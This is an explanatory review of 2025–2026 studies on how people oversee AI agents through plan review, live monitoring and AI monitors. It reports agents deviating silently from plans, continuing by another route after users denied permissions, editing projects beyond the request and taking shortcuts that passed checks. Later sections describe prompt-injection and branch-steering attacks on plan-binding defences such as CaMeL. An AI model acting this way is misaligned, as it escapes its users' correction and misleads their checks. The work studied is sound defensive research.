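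One task asked for the difference between walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. Partway through, the user added that the journey should start at Randyland, an attraction in Pittsburgh. In a failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. In a successful run, it changed the field and recalculated the route. After interrupting an agent, a user should check the page it is working on as well as its reply.

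Opus succeeded 57% of the time when the message came four-fifths of the way through the run, and 47% when it came one-fifth of the way through. The test measured whether the agent completed the task, not the harm it did before the message arrived, so these results don't show that waiting is safe. Timings can't be compared reliably for some other models because the published table repeats identical rows under different models' names.

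Zou and colleagues did not test agents that had the complete request from the start, so they cannot separate the difficulty of handling an interruption from the difficulty of the task. All six models are from 2025, and newer ones may recover more often. But the simulated user always knew what was wrong and explained it clearly. A person who has noticed only that the total looks too high gives the agent less information.

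### Choices that nobody showed the user

Sometimes an agent makes an important choice without asking about it or mentioning it in its summary. For example, it may drop incomplete records from a data analysis, which changes the population that the results describe. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built AgentMonBench to test whether AI monitors can find such choices in software projects. It has three sets of 100 cases:

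- *SpecGAP:* The researchers deleted requirements from a project's description. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the shortened description leaves open.
- *SilentSwap:* The researchers made five changes to each program that contradict its description but pass its existing tests. One example is a scoring program that accepts answers with a similar meaning instead of only exact matches.
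- *FeedbackTrace:* The monitor reads a record of a real coding session that stops just before the user objected to something. It has to identify the decision behind the objection.

FeedbackTrace is the closest of these to live monitoring, because the monitor sees only what happened before the user spoke up. Two other language models graded the eight models' answers and gave them between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 for identifying the decision. The eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases.

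Sun and colleagues also tested a tool that groups the record by what the user asked, what the agent did and how it responded. With this tool, the models cited correct evidence in 37% to 61% of cases, and seven of the eight became better at identifying the decision. Without the tool, the three models that the researchers analysed by session length cited correct evidence in an average of 67% of cases from the shortest third of sessions and 42% from the longest third.

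The researchers then added the tool to Codex for five research tasks. In one, Codex responded to a failure with a fallback that changed how the experiment was randomized. In another, a test of an online service passed only because it reused a stored response. Codex disclosed both problems with the added reviews, but neither without them. These five selected cases don't show how often the reviews would lead to such disclosures.

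An AI monitor may help a user know where to look, but the best models in AgentMonBench still missed many decisions users cared about. The benchmark did not measure whether people can find such decisions, or whether they decide well once a monitor points them out.

### Which errors only monitoring can reveal

Many execution errors are still visible in the result. If an agent selects the wrong day in an airline's booking calendar, the confirmation email will show the error, but only monitoring the agent or asking the user to confirm the action can reveal it before payment.

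Other execution errors may leave no sign in the result. The aquarium answer looks the same whether the agent found the youth price or estimated it, and a correct ticket does not show that the agent also gave personal details to a site that did not need them. A user could find these errors later in a full record of the run, but by then the agent would already have shared the details.

No study here reliably measures how often people catch consequential errors while watching a current agent. Three of six people noticed the estimated price, and supervisors avoided about half of the manipulations that Operator had left to the user. People did similarly or worse when checking finished work, catching 13 of 24 wrong answers and 28 of 71 silent defects. As a rough estimate, people miss about half of the errors that are not obvious, even in studies where checking is their job. In ordinary use, they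 may not be watching at all. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) reports four forms of oversight from interviews with 17 developers, and real-time monitoring is only one of them.

The earlier worked example assumed a higher success rate, with monitoring catching and correcting 60% of errors. At 40%, monitoring is better than plan review only when an error would cause a loss of more than 220 minutes, up from about 106 minutes at 60%. At 25%, monitoring prevents no more errors than plan review in that example, takes longer, and catches errors later, so plan review is better however large the loss.

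## Measurements of whether agents follow their plans

In the worked example that compares plan review with monitoring, each task has a 20% chance of an execution error. These errors include harmful departures from a sound plan. If agents depart from their plans more often than that, plan review misses more of what goes wrong. In the Waypoint experiment, agents followed 42 of the 51 requests that the researchers could trace from an accepted plan to the result. Three other studies each analysed thousands of runs, but no user had approved the plans in those runs.

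### How researchers score adherence

To measure how closely an agent follows its plan, researchers have to decide what counts as one unit of the plan and which recorded actions match it. They also need rules for how to score extra steps, steps taken out of order, and changes to the plan that the agent states openly.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, use large units. They study coding agents that fix bugs, and divide the work into four phases: navigation (finding the relevant code), reproduction (writing a test that shows the bug), patch (editing the code) and validation (testing the fix). Software labels each action in the agent's log with its phase. A new test counts as reproduction if the agent writes it before editing the program, and as validation if the agent writes it afterwards. The researchers then calculate three scores:

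- *Coverage* is the share of the plan's phases that occur at least once.
- *Order* is the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- *Fidelity* is the number of phases in the plan, divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined. It falls when the agent adds a type of work that the plan does not include.

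The overall compliance score is (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3). In one run, the agent did reproduction first, then navigation, patch and validation, and failed to fix the bug. It covered every phase and added none, but only three phases were in order, so it scored (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.91. Another agent, which also failed to fix its bug, went from navigation to patch and submitted its work without writing a test. Its coverage and order were both 0.5 and its fidelity was 1, so it scored 0.63.

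Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, use smaller units, the individual steps in an agent's written plan. Their software counts the plan as maintained only if it can match every checkable step to an action, in the declared order. Extra actions in between do not matter. In one simulated household task, the agent planned to take a mug from the countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. It visited two countertops before taking the mug, which still counts as following the plan. But an agent that misses one of ten checkable steps gets the same result as one that misses all ten.

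Oota and colleagues also measure how much of a plan the agent completes. If the agent openly revises its plan, they compare its actions with the revised version. This avoids penalizing sensible replanning, but an agent can reach a perfect score by removing the steps it has not done from its plan.

Phases are easy to label reliably. Two researchers labelled 320 actions by hand for *From Plan to Action*, and they agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the software (0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Judging whether a run followed a plan written in ordinary language is much harder. In a study by Oota and colleagues, two people judged the same 100 household runs and agreed on 71 of them, which is 0.35 on a similar scale. The software that judged these runs agreed with them about as poorly as they agreed with each other, so its adherence rates are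 only rough estimates.

### Adherence and success can come apart

Suppose the flight agent's plan has six steps: search one comparison site, search another, keep the flights that fit the dates, choose the cheapest one under £250, enter the passenger's details, and pay. In one run, the agent does all six in order and buys a £240 ticket that does not include the suitcase the user needs. The run gets a perfect adherence score but fails the task because the plan had no step for checking the baggage allowance.

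In another run, the second comparison site crashes. The agent searches the airline's own site instead, finds a £235 fare that includes a suitcase, and books it. It has completed five of the six planned steps and added one. Coverage and order are both 5/6, fidelity is 6/7, and the overall score is 0.84. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the agent has not maintained its plan, even though the user would prefer this run.

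An adherence score measures how well the plan predicts the agent's actions. The user needs other evidence to know whether those actions achieve the goal.

### Plans that researchers gave to agents

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Most of the runs were attempts to fix 497 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of problems from real software projects.

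The standard plan was navigation, reproduction, patch and validation, in that order. The researchers compared it with seven variations. One had no plan, two each left out a phase, two each added a type of work, one put the patch before reproduction, and one repeated the standard plan every five steps.

These plans were general instructions in the agent's prompt. Researchers chose them, no user approved them, and they were the same for every bug. A plan that a user approves usually names particular files and changes. The agent can depart from such a plan in more ways, but the plan also fits the task better, so the results could overestimate or underestimate how closely agents follow approved plans.

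With the standard plan, Devstral-small consistently covered the four phases in order but also did work outside the plan, such as running the project's existing tests. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but often skipped phases or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance overall.

The table gives average compliance with six variations. In each cell, the first number is for runs that fixed the bug and the second is for runs that did not.

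| Plan | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Devstral-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reproduction | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| No validation | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Existing tests added | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.34 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| Final summary added | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.89 |
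| Patch before reproduction | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.81 |
| Standard plan with reminders | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.91 |

Some of this compliance is behavior the agent would have shown without the plan. Devstral-small mostly followed the standard sequence even when it had no plan. When the plan put the patch before reproduction, it often kept to its usual order. Its order score in successful runs was 0.75 with that plan, compared with 0.99 for the standard plan with reminders.

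The scores can also penalize good work. If the plan leaves out validation and the agent tests its fix anyway, its fidelity falls.

With the standard plan, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan significantly more closely in successful runs than in failed ones, but DeepSeek-V3 did not. GPT-5 mini followed it slightly more closely in failed runs, though this difference could be due to chance. GPT-5 mini also followed the plan more closely on harder bugs, which it was more likely to get wrong.

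On SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection, compliance was 13% lower on average. Agents often moved back and forth between reading and editing code without reaching validation. This result comes from only 31 bugs, but it suggests that agents follow a general plan less closely on harder tasks, where a user may have more need for it.

### Poor plans, missing plans and reminders

Every model fixed fewer bugs when the whole plan was removed. But removing only one phase could do more harm, and Liu, Dehghan and colleagues conclude that a poor plan, meaning an incomplete one, is worse than none. When the plan left out reproducing the bug, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small did so less consistently than with no plan at all, and their success rates dropped notably. The incomplete plan seems to have discouraged a useful step that these models tend to take unprompted.

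When the plan left out validation, GPT-5 mini did much worse but DeepSeek-V3 did only slightly worse. DeepSeek-R1's failures are weak evidence about the quality of the plans because they came partly from malformed tool calls. It produced these on 349 bugs when the plan left out reproduction, and on 413 when the researchers only added a final summary.

This finding matters for plan review because deleting a step may make the agent perform worse. Participants in the experiment by He and colleagues deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them. Adding steps can also hurt performance. DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs when its plan started with running existing tests, probably because the long test output led it to work on irrelevant problems.

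Following a complete plan sometimes caused failures too. In 96 cases across the four models, a model fixed a bug without a plan but not with the standard one. Repeated runs showed that most of these were due to chance, but 31 were consistent. In the cases the researchers inspected, the agent followed the instruction to reproduce the bug but wrote a faulty test, then repeatedly changed its code to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct fix. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues warn that the model may have remembered some of these fixes from its training data.

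Reminders raised the success rate with all four models. Compliance increased for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the other three. Reminders may therefore help mainly by keeping the agent on its task, even when they do not make it follow the plan more closely.

### Plans that agents wrote themselves

Oota and colleagues studied plans that the agents had written, which is closer to how plan modes work. They used three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The tasks were 134 simulated household chores, 1,341 web tasks from Mind2Web, 204 web tasks from WebArena, and 500 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. They repeated the experiments three times.

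Each agent first chose one of four planning patterns. In a sequential plan, the agent does one step at a time and updates the rest as it learns more. A predefined plan is fixed from the start. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals with their own steps. In a search plan, the agent writes several alternatives. The agent then worked freely with the plan in its prompt, much as a coding agent does after a user accepts its plan.

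The table shows how often agents maintained the plan under the all-or-nothing rule. Each range runs from the lowest model to the highest.

| Tasks | All plans | Sequential | Predefined | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 21.5–27.4% | 30.5–49.4% | Too few | 0.8–11.4% |
| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6% | 51.0–69.8% | 15.1–29.0% | 14.5–22.6% |
| Bug fixing | 12.1–25.4% | 21.4–23.0% | 28.2–29.6% | 14.5–17.3% |
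| WebArena | 42.2–67.9% | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The bug-fixing figures for each pattern cover only two models. Agents rarely chose search plans, and the rule does not suit those plans because they contain competing alternatives. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its summary gives 22–45% for the first three sets of tasks, but its results table includes the 12.1% shown here. Its text also gives a different range for WebArena.

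Hierarchical plans did worst on all three sets of tasks for which there are figures. But they were also longer, averaging about 6 to 11 steps compared with 3 to 5 for sequential plans, and a longer plan gives the agent more chances to miss a step. If an agent had an 80% chance of carrying out each step, it would complete a five-step plan 33% of the time and a ten-step plan 11% of the time. DeepSeek-V4's results on Mind2Web are close to this, at 39% for plans with four or five steps and 10% for plans with eight to ten. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, agents abandoned a quarter of their stated steps, which is also roughly consistent with an 80% chance per step.

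A user who approves a plan of ordinary length should therefore expect the agent to skip at least one step or take it out of order, but the low percentages do not mean that agents ignore most of what they write. For household chores, plan length mattered even more than this calculation predicts. Gemma-4 maintained about half of its plans with four or five steps but only 5% of those with six or seven.

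### Completing the plan and completing the task

Oota and colleagues also built separate software for each planning pattern to make the agent follow the plan's declared structure. DeepSeek-V4's success rate on household chores rose from 48% to 92% with search plans, though some of that gain comes from trying several plans and keeping the best run. Hierarchical plans, which get only one attempt, reached 84%. In bug fixing, the best pattern raised the success rate from 36% to 44%.

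Completing more of a plan did not reliably lead to more success. Agents using the software for sequential plans completed every step for the household chores but succeeded at only 55–66% of the chores. In bug fixing, DeepSeek-V4 completed all the steps of its sequential plans and fixed about 40% of the bugs. With predefined plans, it completed only 30% of the steps within the limit on actions but still fixed 37% of the bugs. The perfect completion rate for sequential plans is less impressive because the agent could revise the remaining steps as it went along.

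An AI judge also predicted success poorly. It graded plans for household chores from 0 to 3 without seeing the outcomes, and the correlation between grade and success never exceeded 0.18, where 1 would be perfect. Most plans got high grades, so the grades varied little. Still, people in earlier experiments had similar trouble telling which plans would work.

### Correcting departures during a run

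Software can also check for departures from the plan while the agent works. In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that labels SWE-agent's actions by phase during the run. If the agent edits the code before finding the bug, or skips testing after an edit, the monitor removes that step from the agent's history and sends a message naming the skipped phase. It also intervenes when the agent repeats a cycle of actions or stays in one phase for too long.

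The researchers tested the monitor on 86 cases in which the agent had shown such problems in at least two of three runs. The table compares results with and without the monitor.

| Model | Cases | Runs that violated the plan | Bugs fixed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 52.9% → 17.6% | 11.8% → 35.3% | 38.1 → 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 73.9% → 17.4% | 8.7% → 21.7% | 41.4 → 28.3 |
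| Devstral-small | 46 | 37.0% → 8.9% | 10.9% → 17.8% | 99.5 → 39.6 |

The percentages correspond to about 19 bugs fixed with the monitor and 9 without it. The comparison is probably biased towards the monitor, because without it a bug counted as fixed only if the agent succeeded in every repeated run. All 86 cases involved repeated cycles, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from better adherence to the plan.

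Agents responded more reliably to the monitor's messages about repeated cycles than to its messages about the plan. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that following the plan can require an agent to go against its own assessment. An agent that has concluded its fix is good enough may submit it without testing, even after the monitor has told it to test.

This kind of monitoring needs no human attention and adds less than ten milliseconds, but it works only when software can reliably recognize the phases. Monitoring plans written in ordinary language would involve the same ambiguity that led two human judges to disagree on 29 of 100 runs.

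### Replanning and silent deviation

Adherence scores do not usually show why an agent departed from its plan. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs, whose descriptions probably contained enough information to find the fault. This looks like sensible adaptation, but the coverage score would be the same if the agent had lost track of the plan.

In justified replanning, the agent learns something that makes the old plan unsuitable and tells the user what it will do instead. In silent deviation, it departs from the plan without telling the user, who still relies on it. This can turn out well, as when the flight agent switches to the airline's site. But the user cannot object to a change they do not know about, and may check the result for the wrong things.

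Liu, Dehghan and colleagues advise against training agents to maximize compliance with their plans. They propose using low compliance as a warning that could trigger a reminder or a revision of the plan. This fits Suchman's view that people work out the details of a plan as they act. The proposal doesn't specify which changes an agent should only report and which need the user's approval.

The number of steps that change is a poor measure of how much a deviation matters to the user. If an agent booking travel skips the second comparison site, it omits a whole search, but the user may lose only a few pounds. Skipping "show me the total before paying" removes one short line from the plan, along with the user's last chance to stop the purchase. The agent can also complete every step in order and still exceed the budget the user approved if the fare rises to £270.

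A better test is whether the user might have refused a plan that included the change. The agent should ask again before it exceeds a limit, shares information with someone new, takes an unplanned irreversible action, or skips a check the user requested. For smaller changes, a note in the final summary may be enough.

Asking about everything would waste the user's time. Suppose each question takes the user 2 minutes, and the user would object to 1 in 50 changes of a certain kind. If each unwanted change wastes 60 minutes, asking saves 1.2 minutes on average, which is less than the question takes. If each wastes 300 minutes, asking saves 6. Approval fatigue would make frequent questions even less worthwhile.

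Software can protect the user by limiting which actions the agent can take, even when the agent does not detect that it is departing from the plan.

### Software that makes a plan binding

Security researchers developed binding plans to protect agents from prompt injection, an attack that uses instructions in a web page, email or other content to redirect the agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called "plan-then-execute", in which the agent fixes a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data and cannot add to the list afterwards. This design is separate from the experiment of the same name by He and colleagues.

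For example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The plan has two calls, the first to read today's calendar and the second to send an email to John's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot make the assistant delete files or write to someone else, but it can change the text of the email to John.

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, adds protection for the information that passes between steps. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

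1. One language model sees the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. It does not see the untrusted content.
2. A second model reads that content and extracts what the program needs, such as an email address. It has no access to tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of information came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks this record against security rules and allows or blocks the call.

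In one example, an agent plans to read the messages in a channel, find Bob's email address and send him a message about a meeting. If an attacker posted a false address in the channel, the agent would follow the plan exactly but send the message to the attacker. A user reading the plan would see nothing wrong. CaMeL tracks where the address came from, so a rule can stop the agent from using one taken from an untrusted message. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore counts an attack as successful if it either adds a call to the plan or corrupts a value that the plan uses.

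CaMeL applies its rules only when the agent reaches the relevant call. *CaMeLoT* presents an extension that checks the whole plan first. The extension maps the paths that the plan's program could take and tests whether any of them breaks a rule. For example, a security team might require an agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If a plan has no approval step, the software rejects it before the agent acts and shows the planning model the path that breaks the rule, so that the model can repair the plan.

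This is a form of automatic plan review that can examine branches a person might overlook. It simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans. It also checks plans only against the rules it has, so it would not detect that the traveller needs a suitcase unless someone had written a rule about luggage.

A less rigid design lets the agent propose actions freely and compares each one with a reference list. In *PlanGuard* (2026), a separate planner makes this list from the user's instruction and the available tools, without seeing any outside content. A second check allows harmless differences, such as "last_week" in the list and "lastweek" in the agent's call. This flexibility is useful, but it again requires judgment about which differences are harmless.

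### Fixed plans for agents that use a screen

Binding plans are harder to write for agents that click and type in ordinary software, because such agents normally look at the screen before each action. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to these agents. Their planner writes the complete plan without seeing the screen, including branches for situations it expects, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. During the run, a second model looks at the screen and answers questions written into the plan, and the answers determine which branch the software follows.

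This prevents attackers from adding actions, but they can still influence which branch of the plan the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". In one attack, they put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included a routine for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and opened the attacker's website. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and adding a check by another model, but versions of their attacks defeated both defences.

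The fixed plan also made the agent less capable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working in the usual way, completed 109 tasks that could be scored automatically. With one fixed plan, the system completed 31 of them (28%). It completed 62 (57%) with at least one of five plans, but a user would benefit only if something could identify the plan that worked. Success depended mainly on the planning model, so the loss should shrink as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies CaMeL to groups of agents, makes the same prediction.

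Better planning will not help when the necessary steps are in text that the planner must not see, as when a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email. Fides, an alternative system, plans one action at a time while hiding untrusted content from the planner. This makes it more flexible, but the user has no complete plan to approve in advance. In tests by Foerster and colleagues, their version of CaMeL processed about twice as much text as an unprotected agent, and Fides processed about 30 times as much as the unprotected agent.

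Foerster and colleagues point out that a user could inspect or approve a complete plan before it runs, but few users could review plans like theirs carefully for an everyday task. The plans averaged 213 lines of code with about 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run would not use. A more practical approach would be for the user to approve a short summary and a few firm limits, and for software to check that the full plan stays within them.

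## Interviews and surveys of how people oversee agents

In most of the experiments above, researchers decided what participants would check. At work, people choose whether to read the plan, watch the run or look only at the result. Several 2026 studies examined these choices through interviews, observation and surveys, mostly with programmers.

### Effort before and after the run

Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used coding agents at work at least weekly, 13 had programmed for seven years or more, and 12 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer.

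Participants talked most about post hoc review, but they also worked hard on co-planning. They drafted plans with the agent, split large tasks into small ones, and sometimes supplied part of the solution. One developer who could not get the agent to produce the right plan wrote the crucial piece of code and gave it to the agent as a starting point. Another thought it was better to settle the design at the start than to change code later.

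They found it hard to judge how much detail a plan needed. One gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may build exactly that route, when the developer wanted a program that lets the length of the break be changed.

How closely developers reviewed the agent's code depended on what it was for. One developer read and approved every line for serious systems, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Developers also had more to review after asking the agent to fix a problem, because it might have changed other parts of the code.

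Participants rarely monitored agents live. Most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning, and the others usually just glanced at it. Some noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

Dhanorkar and Passi hypothesize that participants saw little need for monitoring because the tasks were small. In production work, participants usually gave agents tasks that took about a minute or less, and they could check the result straight afterwards. The hypothesis is plausible, but it fits less well with prototypes, where one developer's agent ran for 20 to 25 minutes. Low stakes may better explain why participants left those runs alone.

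Two participants described correcting an agent partway through as inefficient and unreliable. One found that the agent did not get back on track even when given the right information, so they stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. The models that Zou and colleagues tested also often failed after an interruption. If users expect to restart anyway, monitoring mainly helps them end a bad run sooner.

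### The plan as a stand-in for the agent's work

Five of the 17 developers treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. They judged finished work partly by how good the plan looked, which took less effort than reading the code. One said, "I just look at the plan", and did not care what the agent did in between. Another had stopped watching every step and instead wrote specifications and task lists that the agent could "blindly follow".

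This shortcut depends on the agent following its plan, and measurements suggest that agents often skip or reorder at least one step. Someone who reads only the plan, even both before and after the run, can miss these changes. One of the programmers interviewed for Waypoint also took this risk.

The interviews don't show how firmly participants held this belief. Dhanorkar and Passi count the effort people put into planning as further evidence of it, but someone who expects an agent to stray from the plan might plan just as carefully. One participant said that the agent sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off "on a tangent".

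Other practitioners are openly doubtful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 62.6% doubted whether agents were taking the actions they claimed. The two studies' findings may differ because their samples differ, but people can also doubt an agent in general and still rely on its plan when they are busy.

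### From monitoring to waiting

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers work and asked them about it. Each developer spent about 40 minutes on their own coding task, using their usual agent and thinking aloud, then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agent.

The researchers combined the diagrams and observations into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, correcting the agent with a new prompt, fixing the work by hand, and updating files that guide the agent in future. Before participants drew anything, the researchers showed them an older model of how people supervise automated machines, which may have influenced the diagrams. Being observed may also have made people more attentive than usual.

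Participants distinguished monitoring from waiting. While waiting, one planned the next task and another sometimes watched YouTube. A third read the agent's output for a while, did something else, then came back and stopped the agent if something seemed wrong.

Monitoring of this kind can miss a brief mistake. If someone watches for 2 minutes in every 10, and the agent does something irreversible at a random moment, there is a 20% chance that they are watching when it happens.

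Park and colleagues then analysed 102 Reddit threads about coding agents, with 12,912 comments. Some developers said that a strong plan let them wait for the agent instead of monitoring it. They said that their agents ran "for days without interruption" and that they had time to manage other agents. Their plans often stated what the agent must not do, which files it could change and which test would show that the work was finished. Some had a second AI model criticize the plan until the two models agreed.

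This account of strong plans comes from the Reddit posts, not the observed sessions. The posts show that a good plan can make people comfortable leaving an agent alone, but not that doing so is safe. Park and colleagues say future studies should test whether more planning reduces later corrections. They chose the threads with the most passages about supervision, so the sample probably overrepresents people with elaborate methods.

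The same discussions describe agents that changed the plan's criteria, added work or drifted from the task during long sessions. A developer who is waiting might not discover such a problem until the run ends. Some developers try to reduce this risk by having software or other agents monitor the run. One built a relay that passes messages between two agents, and stops and alerts the developer if anything strange happens.

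Reddit users also wrote more about planning and review than about monitoring. The researchers collected 366 excerpts about review, 204 about planning, 74 about waiting and 73 about monitoring from the first 30 threads. These counts measure what people discuss, which may differ from how they spend their time.

### Disagreement about live monitoring

Surveys suggest that live monitoring is much more common than the interviews by Dhanorkar and Passi imply. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered a question about how they oversee agents, and they could choose more than one answer.

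| Reported form of oversight | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

At least ten people must have chosen both the first and fourth answers, because the two add up to more than 100%. The answers are compatible, since a person may watch one task closely and ignore another, and someone who stopped an agent once last month can truthfully say they interrupt agents.

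The difference in wording may explain much of the disagreement. Dhanorkar and Passi asked people to describe their work and found that monitoring was rare, whereas the surveys asked whether people monitored agents at all. The surveys also came a year later, when agents could work on longer tasks, and included people from many more organizations.

The studies also differ on whether correcting an agent midway is worthwhile. Two developers in the earlier interviews distrusted it, but some of Park and colleagues' participants sent new prompts during a run without stopping the agent. When they saw a fundamental problem, they stopped it and returned to planning. Small corrections may work midway even if changes of direction do not, but none of these studies measured how often either succeeded.

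Wu and colleagues asked why people intervened. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than the user had asked for (51%). Only 34% intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Some of these interventions, such as those over a misunderstood task, probably corrected planning errors. An unrequested change is more likely to be an execution error.

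Many users would rather have the agent pause at particular moments than watch it constantly. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted a pause before changes to critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted one when instructions were ambiguous. Among people who had intervened because an agent changed too much, 59% wanted it to check in when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others. In a smaller survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how much freedom a coding agent has, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at important milestones.

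### Careful code review and careless approvals

People who review code carefully do not necessarily review actions carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 people said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Of these, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, and the difference was not statistically significant.

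The survey covered seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading passwords or other secrets. The 61% counts anyone who often approved at least one type without close review, so it is not the share of actions approved that way. Approving a familiar, low-risk action quickly can also be sensible. But 21% of respondents often approved requests to read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, and 36% did so for requests to use the internet or a connected tool.

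Reviewing the code later may not reveal deleted data or an exposed password, yet only 20% of respondents logged or audited the agent's actions.

In the survey, people who gave agents more freedom in planning also approved all seven types of action more often without close review. This is only a correlation between self-reported habits, but it gives no sign that people who let an agent plan by itself compensate by checking its actions more closely.

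Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make people more careful either. Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other respondents. The association remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Wu and colleagues suggest that some people may give approvals less attention because they watch the agent's output instead, but have not tested this.

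In the study by Salerno and colleagues, a third of survey respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. One interviewee noticed that the requests were similar and "stopped caring". Another said they had three hours to deliver some work, which left no time to read what the agent produced.

An agent may carry on with a task after a user denies its requests. One interviewee denied several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in another way. Codex may have found a method that the interviewee would have accepted, but the interviewee could not tell whether it had respected the refusals. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. The agent had permission to edit those files, so a permission check would not have caught the problem. A plan that named the project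 would at least have given the user something to compare the changes with.

### A laboratory that checks the method

In software, people often accept work because it passes its tests. Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and Passi took passing tests as a sign that the code was correct. Scientists need to know how an agent reached a result, because a correct number can come from an invalid method.

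*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. The team runs the agents under set conditions, then examines their results, logs and failures. It doesn't watch them continuously either. Passi also co-wrote the interview study with Dhanorkar, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

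In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on versus off. The scientists expected it to calculate each fly's average speeds and then average those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed what the agent had done.

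Passi and Singh describe the procedure the scientists expected but not a plan written by the agent, so the shortcut could have been a planning error or an execution error. If the agent had written the correct procedure and then ignored it, a scientist who checked the plan instead of the work would have accepted the result.

The team's lead researcher also checks intermediate results. In an analysis of walking flies, he plots the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. This takes much less effort than following every action, but it misses some errors. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one. An agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the code will still run and the plot will still look plausible.

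Like the developers, the team disagreed about how much to specify in advance. A detailed prompt leaves the agent less room to choose a bad method, but if the prompt supplies the whole solution, success is weak evidence of the agent's ability. That problem matters less to someone who just wants the task done, although writing out every step can defeat the purpose of delegating it.

The laboratory exists to evaluate agents, so its scientists probably examine each run more closely than ordinary users would. The fly example shows that this closer examination can reveal an error that isn't visible in the result, but it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

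### Errors that people cannot report

People can report where they put their attention, but not the errors they never noticed. Suppose two programmers each say they caught three errors last month by watching their agents. If one agent made four errors and the other made thirty, the first programmer caught 75% and the second 10%, yet their survey answers would be the same. To tell them apart, researchers need to plant errors or examine a full record of what the agents did.

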